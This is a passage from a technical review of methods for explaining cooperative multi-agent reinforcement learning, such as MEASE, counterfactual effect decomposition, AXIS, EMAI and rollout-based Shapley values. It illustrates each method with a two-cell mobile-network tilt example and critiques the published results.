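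In the second study, 21 other participants used the answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions to predict what four robots would do. With the new answers, they made significantly more correct predictions for all three types of question and took no longer to respond. They also rated the new answers higher on all seven measures. Some of this advantage comes from the test's design, because one question asked participants to select every task that *could* come next, and the pooled answers never listed uncertain tasks. Still, the study shows that people can use "may" conditions without slowing down. Both groups came from university mailing lists and had average ages of 23 and 24, so network operators might respond differently.

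### Sequences of joint actions

Boggess and colleagues explain which tasks a team completes, but an operator may want to follow the actions themselves. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *MEASE*, condense long sequences of joint actions into a short script. Their system uses an episodic memory, a network that stores whole sequences of events in a readable form:

1. It records which agent did what, and when, and stores similar events as one pattern.
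2. It stores each run as an ordered sequence of these patterns, together with the outcome, and merges similar runs.
3. It divides the sequence into time intervals and averages the events in each.
4. It keeps only the actions that at least M agents took (two in the experiments) and combines consecutive intervals with the same actions.

Wai and colleagues applied this to 1,000 runs in each of four tasks. In one, three agents had to balance a ball on a platform and move it to a target. The memory reduced 99,964 events to 3,883 patterns of events and 59 patterns of whole runs. In another, four tanks fought an enemy group in the strategy game StarCraft II. In the resulting script, the tanks keep their distance and spread out until step 9, advance until step 12, and then attack enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in that order.

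To test the script, the researchers made the tanks follow it instead of their trained policy. The tanks won 93.2% of the fights, compared with 93.7% under the trained policy. When the researchers removed the spreading-out phase, the tanks won only 19.8%. This is good evidence that spreading out matters to the script's success, which reading the script alone could not have shown.

This is weaker evidence that the script explains the policy. Tanks that follow a script ignore everything they observe, which works here because the fight involves little randomness. A script for the two cells would fail as soon as the crowd moved at a different time of day. The script also gives the time of each action but not the conditions that triggered it. Wai and colleagues leave adding these conditions to future work. In their user study, 31 people gave the explanations median ratings of 3.8 to 4.0 out of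 5 for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction, but the study didn't test whether the explanations helped them predict anything.

The fourth step causes another problem for networks. If A shrinks and B expands throughout an interval, only one agent takes each action, so a threshold of two removes both actions. The script would keep the intervals in which both cells shrink and drop the coordination that earns 90. Setting M to 1 avoids this but also keeps every isolated action. The threshold works better for teams whose members cooperate by doing the same thing, such as firing at one target, than for teams whose members complement each other.

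### The cost of complete records

Collecting every agent's log gives an explainer more data, but the number of situations to explain grows faster. If we reduce each of the four signal measures in Bouton and colleagues' antenna design to "high" or "low", one cell has 16 possible descriptions and the 27 cells together have about 3 × 10³², the same as the number of joint actions. A month of logs at 15-minute intervals contains only 2,880 joint observations. Unless conditions in the cells were closely correlated, an explainer asked about one exact joint state would rarely find a second example of it.

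Trained teams visit far fewer states than they could. In the 2022 experiments, search-and-rescue teams of three, four and five robots reached 63, 732 and 839 abstract joint states, and a team of 19 warehouse robots reached only 114. But these robots repeated short missions in small grids, and a mobile network's traffic is more varied.

Each extra agent also slows the search for a short logical expression, whose running time can grow exponentially with the number of agents times the number of predicates. With the filter, the 2022 method answered every question in less than four seconds, but without it, the method failed to answer "when" and "why not" questions within an hour for as few as four search-and-rescue robots. An engineer could filter the antenna data in the same way by keeping one high-or-low measure for a cell and for each of its six nearest neighbours. That leaves 2⁷ = 128 combinations,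 with an average of about 22 examples each in a month of logs, but the explanation can then mention only those seven measures.

The logs must also line up in time if the method compares actions step by step, as MEASE does. Suppose the crowd moves at noon, so A switches from shrinking to expanding and B from expanding to shrinking. If A's log runs one interval late, its last "shrink" appears next to B's first, and the merged record wrongly shows both cells shrinking at noon.

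Hasse diagrams don't need synchronised clocks, but a missing log can still change the answer. Without agent 2's record in the earlier example, nothing connects A to C, so A changes from a condition that must hold to one that may hold. Agent 4 also appears to complete C alone, so a query about when agents 2 and 4 complete it together would return no examples.

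## What would have happened if one agent had acted differently?

Even complete logs cover only the actions the team took. To find out how much A's shrinking mattered, we need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without it.

### The procedure

A counterfactual for one agent takes four steps:

1. Reconstruct the situation, including the random events that affected it, such as users' movements.
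2. Replace one agent's action with a specific alternative.
3. Run the situation forward while the other agents follow their own policies.
4. Compare the new outcome with the real one.

The rerun has to keep the same random events because they also affect the outcome. Suppose a stadium emptied just after A shrank. If the rerun left out the crowd, the comparison would mix A's effect with the crowd's. In a simulator, an engineer can reuse the random seed, the number from which the program generates its random events. Even this can fail, because one extra handover of a user between cells may change the order in which the program draws random numbers, and so change every later event.

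The alternative action also has to be specific. The answer to "What if B hadn't expanded?" may depend on whether B would have kept its coverage the same or shrunk it.

### Why the two cells' effects add up to too much

Take the case in which A's load is high and B's is low. A shrinks, B expands, and the reward is 90.

| Change | Reward | Loss compared with 90 |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its coverage, B still expands | 65 | 25 |
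| B keeps its coverage, A still shrinks | 55 | 35 |
| Both keep their coverage | 60 | 30 |

The two single-agent losses add up to 60 points, but the two actions together gained only 30. The earlier comparison of all four entries in the edge's table showed that A's action alone contributes −5 points, B's alone contributes 5, and the combination adds another 30. Undoing either action removes those 30 points, so both losses include them, giving −5 + 30 = 25 for A and 5 + 30 = 35 for B.

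Each figure correctly describes what would have happened if that cell alone had kept its coverage, but the two can't serve as shares of the credit, since A would get 83% of the 30 points and B 117%. Counterfactuals can also assign too little credit. If either of two cells could have served a crowd alone, each counterfactual would show no loss, and neither cell would get credit even though the crowd needed one of them. Dividing the credit consistently requires averaging over subgroups of agents, as Shapley values do.

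### Holding the other agents fixed or letting them react

The two cells choose simultaneously and only once, so B can't react to a change by A. Now suppose both cells choose again at 12:15, and the operator cares about service after that. Because A shrank its coverage at noon, some of its users moved to B, and B kept its coverage at 12:15. If A had kept its coverage at noon, those users would have stayed in A's overloaded cell, and B would have expanded again. The rewards below are invented, and A takes the same action at 12:15 in every case.

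| A's action at noon | B keeps at 12:15 | B expands again at 12:15 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink | 80 (what happened) | 75 |
| Keep | 50 | 70 |

If A had kept its coverage and B could react, the reward would have fallen from 80 to 70, a loss of 10. With B's later action held fixed, the reward would have fallen to 50, a loss of 30. The loss of 10 is the relevant figure for deciding whether to overrule A, because it is what the operator would have seen. The loss of 30 shows how much the outcome depended on A's action, given what B did at 12:15. B's reaction would have reduced the loss by 20.

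### Splitting an effect into two parts

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) uses a hospital example to show why other agents' reactions matter. An AI system suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and a clinician can override it. A different suggestion might have saved the patient only because it would have changed how the clinician responded, not because the treatment was better. In that case, crediting the AI system with the whole effect would be misleading.

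Their solution uses three versions of events. In the first, the agent takes the alternative action. In the second, it takes its real action. In the third, it again takes its real action, but selected agents later behave as they did in the first version, while everyone else behaves as in the second. The difference in outcome between the third version and the second is the effect that passes through the selected agents.

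Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use this idea to split an action's total effect. Write Y(x, y) for the expected outcome if the environment responds to action x while all later actions are those that would have followed action y. With a for the real action and a′ for the alternative, the formula is:

Y(a′, a′) − Y(a, a) = [Y(a, a′) − Y(a, a)] − [Y(a, a′) − Y(a′, a′)]

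The left side is the total effect. The first bracket is the part of it that passes through later actions, including the agent's own. The second, the "reverse state-specific effect", compares the outcome with and without the real action's effect on the environment, while later actions stay as they would have been after the alternative action. The formula is exact because Y(a, a′) appears twice and cancels.

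For the cells at 12:15, the first bracket is 75 − 80 = −5 and the second is 75 − 70 = 5, so the total is −5 − 5 = −10. This calculation doesn't include the loss of 30 with B's action held fixed. Adding that loss to the first bracket would give −35, not −10. The paper reports a similar mismatch in one of its experiments.

This split makes B's reaction look harmful, with an effect of −5, because it evaluates B's second expansion in a situation where A had shrunk and nobody needed the expansion. Changing the environment first and B's action second gives −30 + 20 = −10. That split is also exact, but in it the same reaction gains 20 points. An operator who wants to know whether B would have helped should therefore look at all four entries in the table.

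### What the split found in practice

Triantafyllou and colleagues then use Shapley values to divide among the agents the part that passes through later actions. They divide the other part among time steps, according to how much knowing the random events at each step would reduce the uncertainty about that part.

In one simulated case, the patient's treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI system at step 10, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. About 37 percentage points of this effect came from how the clinician and the AI system would have acted afterwards, and about 45 came from the change in the patient's condition. Almost all of those 45 points depended on the patient's state at step 13. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI system's responses should receive 73.5% of the blame, since the other 26.5%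 of the effect is attributed to those responses.

A larger test began with 600 failed treatments and selected 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. The researchers calculated the effects through the clinician and through the AI system separately, but the sum differed from the combined effect by up to 95%, whereas the Shapley values added up to the combined effect. The clinician's share fell as the simulated clinician trusted the AI system more, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode it. A correct method should show this pattern, although this is an easy case to get right.

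In another experiment, a language model instructed two simulated robots to deliver objects. The researchers forced one robot to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the language model responded by sending that robot to a different destination. The method attributed all of the effect that passed through agents to this robot and none to the language model, because instructions don't change the environment until a robot follows them. In a mobile network, a central coordinator could likewise score zero even though its messages had redirected every cell.

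The method assumes that every agent's policy uses the full state, which isn't true of cells with local observations. To apply the method to such cells, an engineer would have to add each cell's observations and history to the causal model. The method also counts agents' reactions only from the next time step. If neighbours exchange messages before choosing their tilts, as in the design by Bouton and colleagues, the engineer would have to model each round of messages as a separate step.

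The answer also depends on an assumption about random events. Suppose a video call survives with probability 0.9 if A shrinks its coverage and 0.6 if A keeps it. A shrank, and the call survived. The probability that the call would also have survived if A had kept its coverage could be anywhere from 56% to 67%, depending on how much the circumstances in which it survives overlap between the two actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume "noise monotonicity", which means that the possible outcomes can be ranked and that, under any action, a higher value of the random variable never produces a lower-ranked outcome. With survival ranked higher, the probability is 67%. Logs can't confirm the assumption, because each call takes place under only one action.

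### A language model that questions a simulator

An operator may want a written explanation rather than a set of scores. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* presents AXIS, a system in which a language model chooses the counterfactuals and writes the explanation. AXIS follows a psychological theory that people prefer to explain an event by causes that correlate with it across many similar situations. If a drunk driver hits a tree, we blame the drinking rather than the tree, because the driver would probably have crashed even without that tree.

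AXIS starts with a user's question and a text description of what the agent in question observed. The language model can then send the simulator four kinds of query:

- *add* a new agent with a given starting point and goal;
- *remove* an agent;
- *what if* an agent had done something else from a given time;
- *what* was an agent doing at a given time.

After each simulation, the language model drafts an explanation and either generates another question or stops. It is limited to ten rounds and averaged about five. In one driving scenario, a user asks why vehicle 0 moved to the left lane. The language model removes vehicle 1 from the simulation, and vehicle 0 then stays in its lane. It also runs a simulation with vehicle 1 present and vehicle 0 forced to stay in its lane, and the drive is slower and less safe. The final explanation is that vehicle 1 had cut in and would have slowed vehicle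 0 down.

For the cells, the matching query would be "What if B had kept its coverage unchanged?" Removing B would answer this poorly, because it would take away B's capacity as well as its expansion.

The researchers tested AXIS in ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. They compared its explanations with those the same language models wrote without a simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 against an expert's account, then used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. Each cell in the table gives the result without AXIS, then with it.

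| Language model | Correctness | Goals predicted | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models. The paper reports gains of at least 7.7%, though its table implies 7.2% for DeepSeek-R1. Goal prediction improved by at least 23% in relative terms for four models, but action prediction got worse for three. Without an explanation, the judge predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions, so some of the explanations did not help.

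These gains are less certain than they look. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 22 questions, in which case a rise from 59% to 73% would mean three more correct answers. The researchers also used the judge's scores to pick the best round for each question, and the AXIS results come from those rounds. An operator would have no expert account to use in choosing a round. The researchers acknowledge that a language model is a biased judge of which explanations people prefer, and they leave a study with human participants to future work.

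AXIS had particular trouble with hidden vehicles. In one scenario, a car stops because another car with priority is stopping, which suggests that a third vehicle is coming from behind a building. The language models either missed such causes or assumed that every other vehicle was hidden. This matters for networks because a cell may also act on indirect signs of a neighbour's state. The language models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better.

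The tests also asked about only one vehicle's actions at a time. AXIS's explanations can mention other agents, but nobody appears to have tested it on questions like "Why did A shrink while B expanded?"

### Which agents could act at random?

With dozens of agents, an operator may first want to know which ones to examine. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, defines an agent as important at a given moment if the team's reward would change a lot were that agent to act at random. Testing every agent at every moment would take too many simulations, so their method, EMAI, learns to predict which agents are important.

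EMAI gives each agent a "mask", a small policy that decides at each step whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. Training rewards the masks for replacing as many actions as possible while keeping the team's total reward close to its original level. The masks learn to replace important agents' actions less often, so a low probability of replacement indicates high importance. The masks train together because some agents may be dispensable one at a time but not all at once.

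To test EMAI's rankings, Chen and colleagues randomised the action of the agent it ranked highest at each step. They divided the resulting change in reward by the change from randomising an agent picked by chance, so a score of 1 is no better than guessing. They compared EMAI with three existing methods, which rank agents by critical moments, learned values or gradients. The seven test tasks came from a combat game, a football game and a set of navigation problems.

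| Task | EMAI | Best other method | Worst other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat, mixed units | 4.34 | 2.87 | 2.45 |
| Combat, 27 against 30 | 1.60 | 1.12 | 0.74 |
| Combat, 8 units | 1.86 | 1.49 | 1.14 |
| Football, counterattack | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| Football, 3 against 1 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Navigation, spreading out | 2.83 | 2.39 | 2.12 |
| Navigation, with communication | 3.63 | 2.86 | 2.21 |

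The paper reports that EMAI improved fidelity by 11% to 118%. The 11% is the difference between 1.22 and 1.10 in the smaller football task. The 118% appears to come from the largest combat task, where EMAI scored 1.60 and the weakest method scored 0.74, which is worse than guessing. EMAI beat the best other method in each task by 11% to 51%.

This test also somewhat favors EMAI, because EMAI trained on the effects of random actions, which the test also measures. Other experiments are more independent of that training. When the researchers added noise to the top-ranked agent's observations, the team lost more reward with EMAI's rankings than with any other method's. When they replaced the top-ranked agent's actions with ones recorded in successful games, the team gained the most with EMAI's rankings. In a survey of 36 people, 75% said EMAI's choices matched their intuition better, and 58%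 found them helpful for spotting flaws in a strategy.

"Fidelity" here means that the method picked an agent whose actions affect the reward, not that it found the agent's reasons. The score also doesn't depend on whether the reward rises or falls. When both cells have a high load, the reward falls from 55 to 45 if A shrinks. Replacing that action with a random one could therefore improve the result, and A would still count as important.

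EMAI has one advantage for an explainer that sees only one agent's observations. Training requires every agent's observations, but each trained mask uses only its own agent's. Cell A could therefore use a mask to estimate its importance from its own load, although the estimate would average over B's possible loads.

### Learning the causal model from logs

In *MACIE*, Weinberg (2025) tries to do without a ready-made model of the environment. The method fits a causal model to recorded states, actions and rewards, replaces each agent's policy with a random one, and uses the model to predict the outcome. It then calculates each agent's contribution, measures how pairs of agents interact, and puts the results into sentence templates.

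The evidence for MACIE is thin. The tests covered 90 episodes of four small tasks with two or three agents. The agents followed simple greedy rules, and seven of the ten had negative contributions, meaning that the team would have done better if that agent had acted randomly. The paper's discussion section describes all the agents in the traffic-light task as contributing positively, but its results table lists negative scores for all three. The claim that MACIE runs 50 to 100 times faster than other methods is based on estimated running times.

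A more basic problem is that the formula for interactions can give the wrong sign. It takes what two agents gain together and subtracts each agent's individual effect. Using the single-agent counterfactuals for the two cells, this gives 30 − 25 − 35 = −30, which MACIE would describe as "interference". But the cells' actions complement each other, and comparing all four table entries gives +30. The error arises because each individual effect already includes the interaction, so the formula subtracts it twice.

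A never keeps its coverage under high load, so if a model is fitted to the logs, its prediction for that case would be a guess based on other situations. Recording some deliberate exploration would help, but the exploration would occasionally make service worse.

### What an operator would need

All of these methods need a simulator or a causal model to produce outcomes that never happened. To let the other agents react, they also need those agents' policies, or at least a way to find out what each agent would do in a new situation. EMAI can treat the policies as black boxes, but it has to run the whole team many times. For AXIS, an earlier version of *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* specifies a simulator that can start from a given joint state and override any agent's policy. Cell A's record contains no simulator, no causal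 model, and no way to find out how the other agents would react.

An engineer could still calculate some counterfactuals in advance and store them at A, like the ready-made explanation suggested earlier, but the stored values would be averages over B's possible loads.

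## How much did each agent contribute to the shared reward?

Undoing A's action alone would have lowered the two cells' reward by 25 points, and undoing B's alone would have lowered it by 35, yet the two actions together raised it by only 30. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides those 30 points into shares for A and B that add up to the total. Beechey and colleagues used it to divide the probability of one agent's action among the features that agent observed. Here it divides the team's reward among the agents.

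### The formula and its properties

Let N be the set of all n agents. For any subgroup C, v(C) is the reward when the members of C act and everyone else counts as absent, minus the reward when all the agents are absent. Agent i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every subgroup C that leaves out i. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution, the amount by which v changes when i joins C. To see where the weight in the first bracket comes from, suppose the agents join the team one at a time in random order. The weight is the probability that the members of C, and nobody else, join before i. The Shapley value is therefore i's average marginal contribution over all possible orders.

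It has four properties:

- *Efficiency*: the agents' values add up to v(N), the team's whole gain.
- *Symmetry*: two agents that add the same amount to every subgroup get the same value.
- *Null player*: an agent that adds nothing to any subgroup gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if the reward is the sum of two parts, an agent's value is the sum of its values for the parts.

Shapley used axioms of this kind to define the value, and the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the formula as the only one that satisfies them. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) showed that requiring them for one game and the games built from its parts is enough to make the formula unique. The null-player property matters here because equal division, which has the other three properties, would credit a cell whose action changed nothing.

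Additivity is useful for antennas because the reward that Terra and colleagues used has a coverage part and a quality part. An engineer could calculate each antenna's value for coverage and for quality separately, and the two would add up to its overall value.

### What does "absent" mean for a cell?

A cell can't leave the network the way a player can leave a game, so someone has to choose a baseline action to represent its absence. Suppose a cell treated as absent keeps its coverage unchanged. When A's load is high and B's is low, the calculation needs only the four rewards in the original table.

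| Order of joining | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 55 − 60 = −5 | 90 − 55 = 35 |
| B, then A | 90 − 65 = 25 | 65 − 60 = 5 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **10** | **20** |

The values add up to the gain of 30. Each cell gets its separate effect (−5 for A and 5 for B) plus half of the 30 points that came from combining the two actions. The equal split follows from the symmetry property, and no measurement could confirm that A contributed 15 of those points.

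A's value of 10 also doesn't show that shrinking loses 5 points if B keeps its coverage and gains 25 if B expands. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that one number per agent cannot account for interaction between agents. One number is enough only if each agent adds the same amount regardless of which other agents are present.

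Now suppose an absent cell is switched off. The rewards below are invented, except for the 90.

| | B off | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| **A off** | 0 | 50 |
| **A shrinks** | 40 | 90 |

A adds 40 and B adds 50, whichever joins first, so those are their Shapley values. The joint action is the same, but the values have risen from 10 and 20 to 40 and 50. The combination effect is now zero (90 − 40 − 50 + 0 = 0). With this baseline, the cells appear to contribute independently, whereas with the "keep" baseline, nearly all of the gain appears to depend on coordination.

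*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients* describes another option, "retention", which averages an absent agent's action over the actions its current policy might take. The two cells' policies are deterministic, so once we know the loads, the average is the action each cell took. Every subgroup therefore earns 90, and both cells get zero credit.

| An absent cell… | A's value | B's value | What the values measure |
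|---|---|---|---|
| keeps its coverage | 10 | 20 | The gain from changing coverage |
| is off | 40 | 50 | The gain from having the cell at all |
| follows its own policy | 0 | 0 | The gain over what the policy usually does in this situation |

No single value is an agent's true contribution, because the value depends on whether the agent is removed or replaced and on which outcome is measured. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for teams of language-model agents, which work on tasks by exchanging text. In a planning task with a coordinating agent, removing agents concentrated the credit on those the team could not run without. Keeping an agent's role but changing its language model spread the credit more evenly. In a simulated medical team, the agents' ranking by credit for diagnostic accuracy was nearly the reverse of their ranking by credit for ethical reasoning.

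Lu and colleagues advise matching the baseline to the change one might make. They wanted to pick the agent whose instructions were most worth rewriting. Picking it by the effect of rewriting led to an average success rate of 48–49%, compared with 44% when they picked it by the effect of removal. By the same reasoning, an operator considering whether to overrule a cell's decision should use "keep" as the baseline, and one who wants to save energy by shutting down a cell at night should use "off".

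### Can A calculate its own share?

The Shapley value of 10 depends on B's load, which A doesn't observe. Suppose both loads are high and the two missing rewards, which are invented here, are 50 if both cells keep their coverage and 55 if only A shrinks. A's contribution is then 55 − 50 = 5 if it joins first and 45 − 55 = −10 if it joins second, an average of −2.5. B's Shapley value is also −2.5, and the two values add up to the loss of 5.

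From A's high load alone, we can therefore calculate only the expected contribution, which is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2.5) = 7.5. A could not calculate this itself, because the calculation requires the rewards and policies of both cells.

The second case also violates an assumption in some work on learned credit. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "superadditive" games, in which two groups never earn less together than the sum of what they earn apart, and considers these suitable for cooperative tasks. With both loads high, each cell gains 5 points by shrinking alone, but the two lose 5 by shrinking together. This can easily happen where cells interfere with each other or leave gaps between them.

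### One value per agent

In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) used Shapley values to explain trained teams of reinforcement-learning agents. Calculating these values exactly requires the reward of every subgroup, and n agents form 2ⁿ subgroups, so they estimated the values by sampling. For each agent, they drew a random subgroup, ran one episode with the agent and one without it, and averaged the difference in reward over M such pairs. This gives each agent one global value, its average contribution to the reward of a whole episode.

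In the first test, three predators chased a prey. The estimates of each predator's contribution differed from the exact values by 5% on average, and predators that caught the prey more often had higher values. When the predators had different speeds, the faster ones had higher values.

A second test, Harvest, showed how such values can help an engineer. Six agents gathered apples from trees that stop producing if agents strip them bare. Five had similar values, and the sixth's was near zero. The researchers watched the game and saw the sixth agent wandering without picking anything. When they removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450. Even with sampling, the calculation was slow, taking about 10 hours on a desktop processor for five agents with a thousand samples each.

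Heuillet and colleagues also compared three substitutes for an absent agent: doing nothing ("no-op"), acting at random, and copying the action of a randomly chosen agent in the subgroup. In Harvest, the values under no-op and random actions differed by an average of 73 reward units, which is about as much as the average agent contributed (450 divided by six, or 75). The values under random and copied actions differed by only about 20.

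The researchers preferred no-op to random actions because agents that move at random damage the team's results, for example by stripping trees. They attribute the lower Shapley values under random actions to this damage, but that seems to conflict with the efficiency property. Under this property, the values add up to the trained team's reward minus the reward of a team made up entirely of substitutes, so harmful substitutes should raise the total. The lower values suggest instead that the random agents picked a fair number of apples by chance.

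Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, later said that no-op gives the most accurate approximation of the true Shapley value. But the exact values that Heuillet and colleagues used for comparison also depend on what is substituted for a missing agent's action. No-op may be a sensible choice, but calling it more accurate requires a separate standard of what an agent contributed.

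Heuillet and colleagues state that their Shapley values cannot explain a single episode or justify a particular action. They attribute this to the randomness of the environment, which makes individual episodes hard to compare, and to the Shapley value being an average over many games. The operator of the two cells wants to know about noon, but would learn only how much A contributes in general.

### A value for a given situation

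Ruggeri, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2024), in *Rollout-based Shapley Values for Explainable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed part of this limit. (Ruggeri also worked on Temporal Policy Decomposition, the method that forecasts one agent's outcomes step by step.) Their change was to measure each subgroup's reward from a specific state s:

v(s, C) = E[ r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … | start in s; only the agents in C act ]

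They use the plain sum of rewards up to the end of the episode, without discounting. Putting this function into the Shapley formula gives a local Shapley value, agent i's expected contribution from state s onwards. The method estimates it with rollouts, which are simulated runs to the end of the episode:

1. Draw a subgroup C of the other agents. Each size from 0 to n − 1 is equally likely, and so is each subgroup of a given size, which reproduces the weights in the formula.
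2. Reset the simulator to s with a chosen random seed, run it with only the agents in C active, and record the total reward.
3. Reset it to s with the *same* seed and run it again with agent i active as well.
4. Subtract the first total from the second. Repeat M times and average the differences.

Heuillet and colleagues started each episode afresh, so chance affected the two episodes in each pair differently. Starting both episodes from the same state and random seed removes much of that noise. Ruggeri and colleagues average an agent's local values over all the time steps of many episodes to get a global value.

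These values explain an agent's contribution from a given state onward, not the contribution of a single action. An agent outside the subgroup stays inactive for the whole rollout, so the value measures what the agent adds by taking part from that state on. The value could be high even if the agent's next action were a mistake, as long as its later actions made up for it. To score the joint action, an engineer could replace actions only at the first step and let every agent follow its policy afterwards. The two methods are equivalent in the two-cell example because it has only one step.

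### Predators and prey

Ruggeri and colleagues first tested the method on three predators chasing one randomly moving prey around two obstacles. They made the outcomes deterministic by fixing the prey's path for each starting state. One rollout then gave a subgroup's exact reward, and eight rollouts covered all the subgroups. This let them compare estimated local values with exact ones over 1,000 episodes.

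They also compared their method with SQDDPG, the algorithm that trained the predators. During training, SQDDPG learns a neural network that predicts each agent's contribution to each subgroup, and it uses the resulting Shapley values to divide the shared reward. These learned values matched the exact values only slightly better than random numbers did, while the rollout estimates matched them more closely at every sample size and improved with more samples.

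Some of this gap exists because SQDDPG's values are defined to discount later rewards and the exact values are not. The more serious problem, according to Ruggeri and colleagues, is that the learned values are accurate only if training went well. An engineer who suspects that the agents are badly trained can't rely on credit scores from the same training. Rollouts show what the agents actually achieve, however well they learned, so Ruggeri's thesis recommends the rollout-based method for monitoring and diagnosing teams.

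However, the accuracy test used only three agents. With four samples per agent, the most it tried, sampling takes 24 rollouts, while the exact calculation takes eight. Sampling needs fewer rollouts only with more agents. For the 27 cells in Bouton and colleagues' deployment, 1,000 samples per cell would take 54,000 rollouts instead of about 134 million, but the paper doesn't test accuracy at that scale.

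In one recorded chase, local values showed that predator 0 had almost no effect from step 5 onward, which was hard to see from the predators' paths. At step 14, just before the catch, the values of predators 1 and 2 dropped sharply. Both were so close to the prey that if either had stopped, the other would have caught it or the prey would have run into one of them. A low value at that moment meant that the team hardly needed any one predator, not that the predators were playing badly.

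### Three antennas

The second test used a simulated base station with three antennas. Each antenna observed its tilt and the average signal quality and strength among its users, and could change the tilt by 1° or leave it alone. The shared reward was the percentage of users with both good quality (SINR of at least 3 dB) and good coverage (signal strength of at least −108 dBm). Episodes lasted 20 steps.

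In one episode with 500 evenly spread users, antennas 0, 1 and 2 started at tilts of 0°, 15° and 2°. Antenna 1 raised its beam to a tilt of 4°, while the other two lowered theirs. Antenna 2 ended up with the highest percentage of well-served users, but antenna 0 had the highest local Shapley values. The simulated area was square, so three antennas could not divide it equally, and antenna 0 covered the largest part. All the values fell during the episode because fewer steps remained to earn rewards. Comparing the raw values at steps 2 and 18 could therefore easily mislead an operator into thinking the antennas had become less useful.

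To check the global values, Ruggeri and colleagues placed users 400 metres from the station in three separate groups, one in front of each antenna. They used cosine similarity to compare the antennas' Shapley values with each antenna's share of the users. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of positive numbers are exactly proportional.

| Setting | Global Shapley values compared with | Cosine similarity |
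|---|---|---|
| Predators, equal speeds | Share of catches | 0.9972 |
| Predators, different speeds | Share of catches | 0.9987 |
| Antennas with 20 users each | Share of users | 0.9995 |
| Antennas with 4, 8 and 16 users | Share of users | 0.9997 |

Cosine similarity is a lenient measure for short lists of positive numbers, so giving the three antennas equal credit in the last setting would still score 0.88. But a score of 0.9997 is a close match, because it means that each antenna's share is off by less than two percentage points.

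The antenna result is less informative about coordination. Random procedures in the simulator ruled out an exact calculation, so Ruggeri and colleagues checked exact values only for the predators. For the antennas, they used each antenna's share of users as a stand-in, which works well here largely because of the test's design. An absent antenna transmitted at 0 watts, and the users were in three separate groups. When an antenna is switched off, the team mainly loses that antenna's own users, so its Shapley value should be close to its share of users whether or not the antennas coordinate well. The test shows that the method gets a case with an obvious answer right, but not how well it divides credit for tilts that depend on each other.

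Transmitting at 0 watts isn't an action the agents could choose, either. Using it as the baseline measures the value of having the antenna, much as the "off" baseline gave A 40 points instead of 10. An antenna with a poor tilt and many users could score higher than a well-tilted neighbour with few users. Leaving the tilt unchanged, which was already an available action, would be a better baseline for judging the agent's decisions.

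The method also needs every agent's policy and a simulator that can return to any chosen state and override any agent. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest learning a model of the system where no simulator exists, but they leave testing this to future work. They also leave networks with several interfering base stations to future work.

### Cheaper scores

Mahjoub and colleagues measure each agent's contribution without evaluating subgroups. At each time step, their method makes one copy of the simulator per agent, replaces that agent's action with a no-op in its copy, and subtracts the resulting team reward from the real one. The agent's "importance" is the average of these differences over an evaluation. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of agents instead of exponentially.

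In a foraging game and a simulated warehouse, these scores correlated strongly with Shapley values. The researchers used the scores to study why some training algorithms did better than others. In the foraging game, agents trained with the more successful algorithm contributed more equally. Agents that did not share a neural network contributed less equally and performed worse. The method replaces only the current action, so it comes closer than the rollout method to explaining a single joint action. However, it counts only the immediate reward, so it misses any later benefit.

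Like the losses of 25 and 35 for the two cells, these single-agent differences need not add up to the team's gain. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), three agents earn 14 together, but their differences add up to 15.

If the operator only wants a ranking, this may not matter much. For their language-model teams, Lu and colleagues report average rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 between single-agent differences and Shapley values. The differences took between about a half and a twelfth as much computation. The correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50 in a task where two agents had the same role. Removing either one changed nothing, so the single-agent differences missed what these agents contributed in smaller groups. This exception is important for mobile networks because their cells often overlap.

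A language model can predict the effect of removing an agent with even less computation, but in one task its predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success when the team failed.

### Scores without a reward

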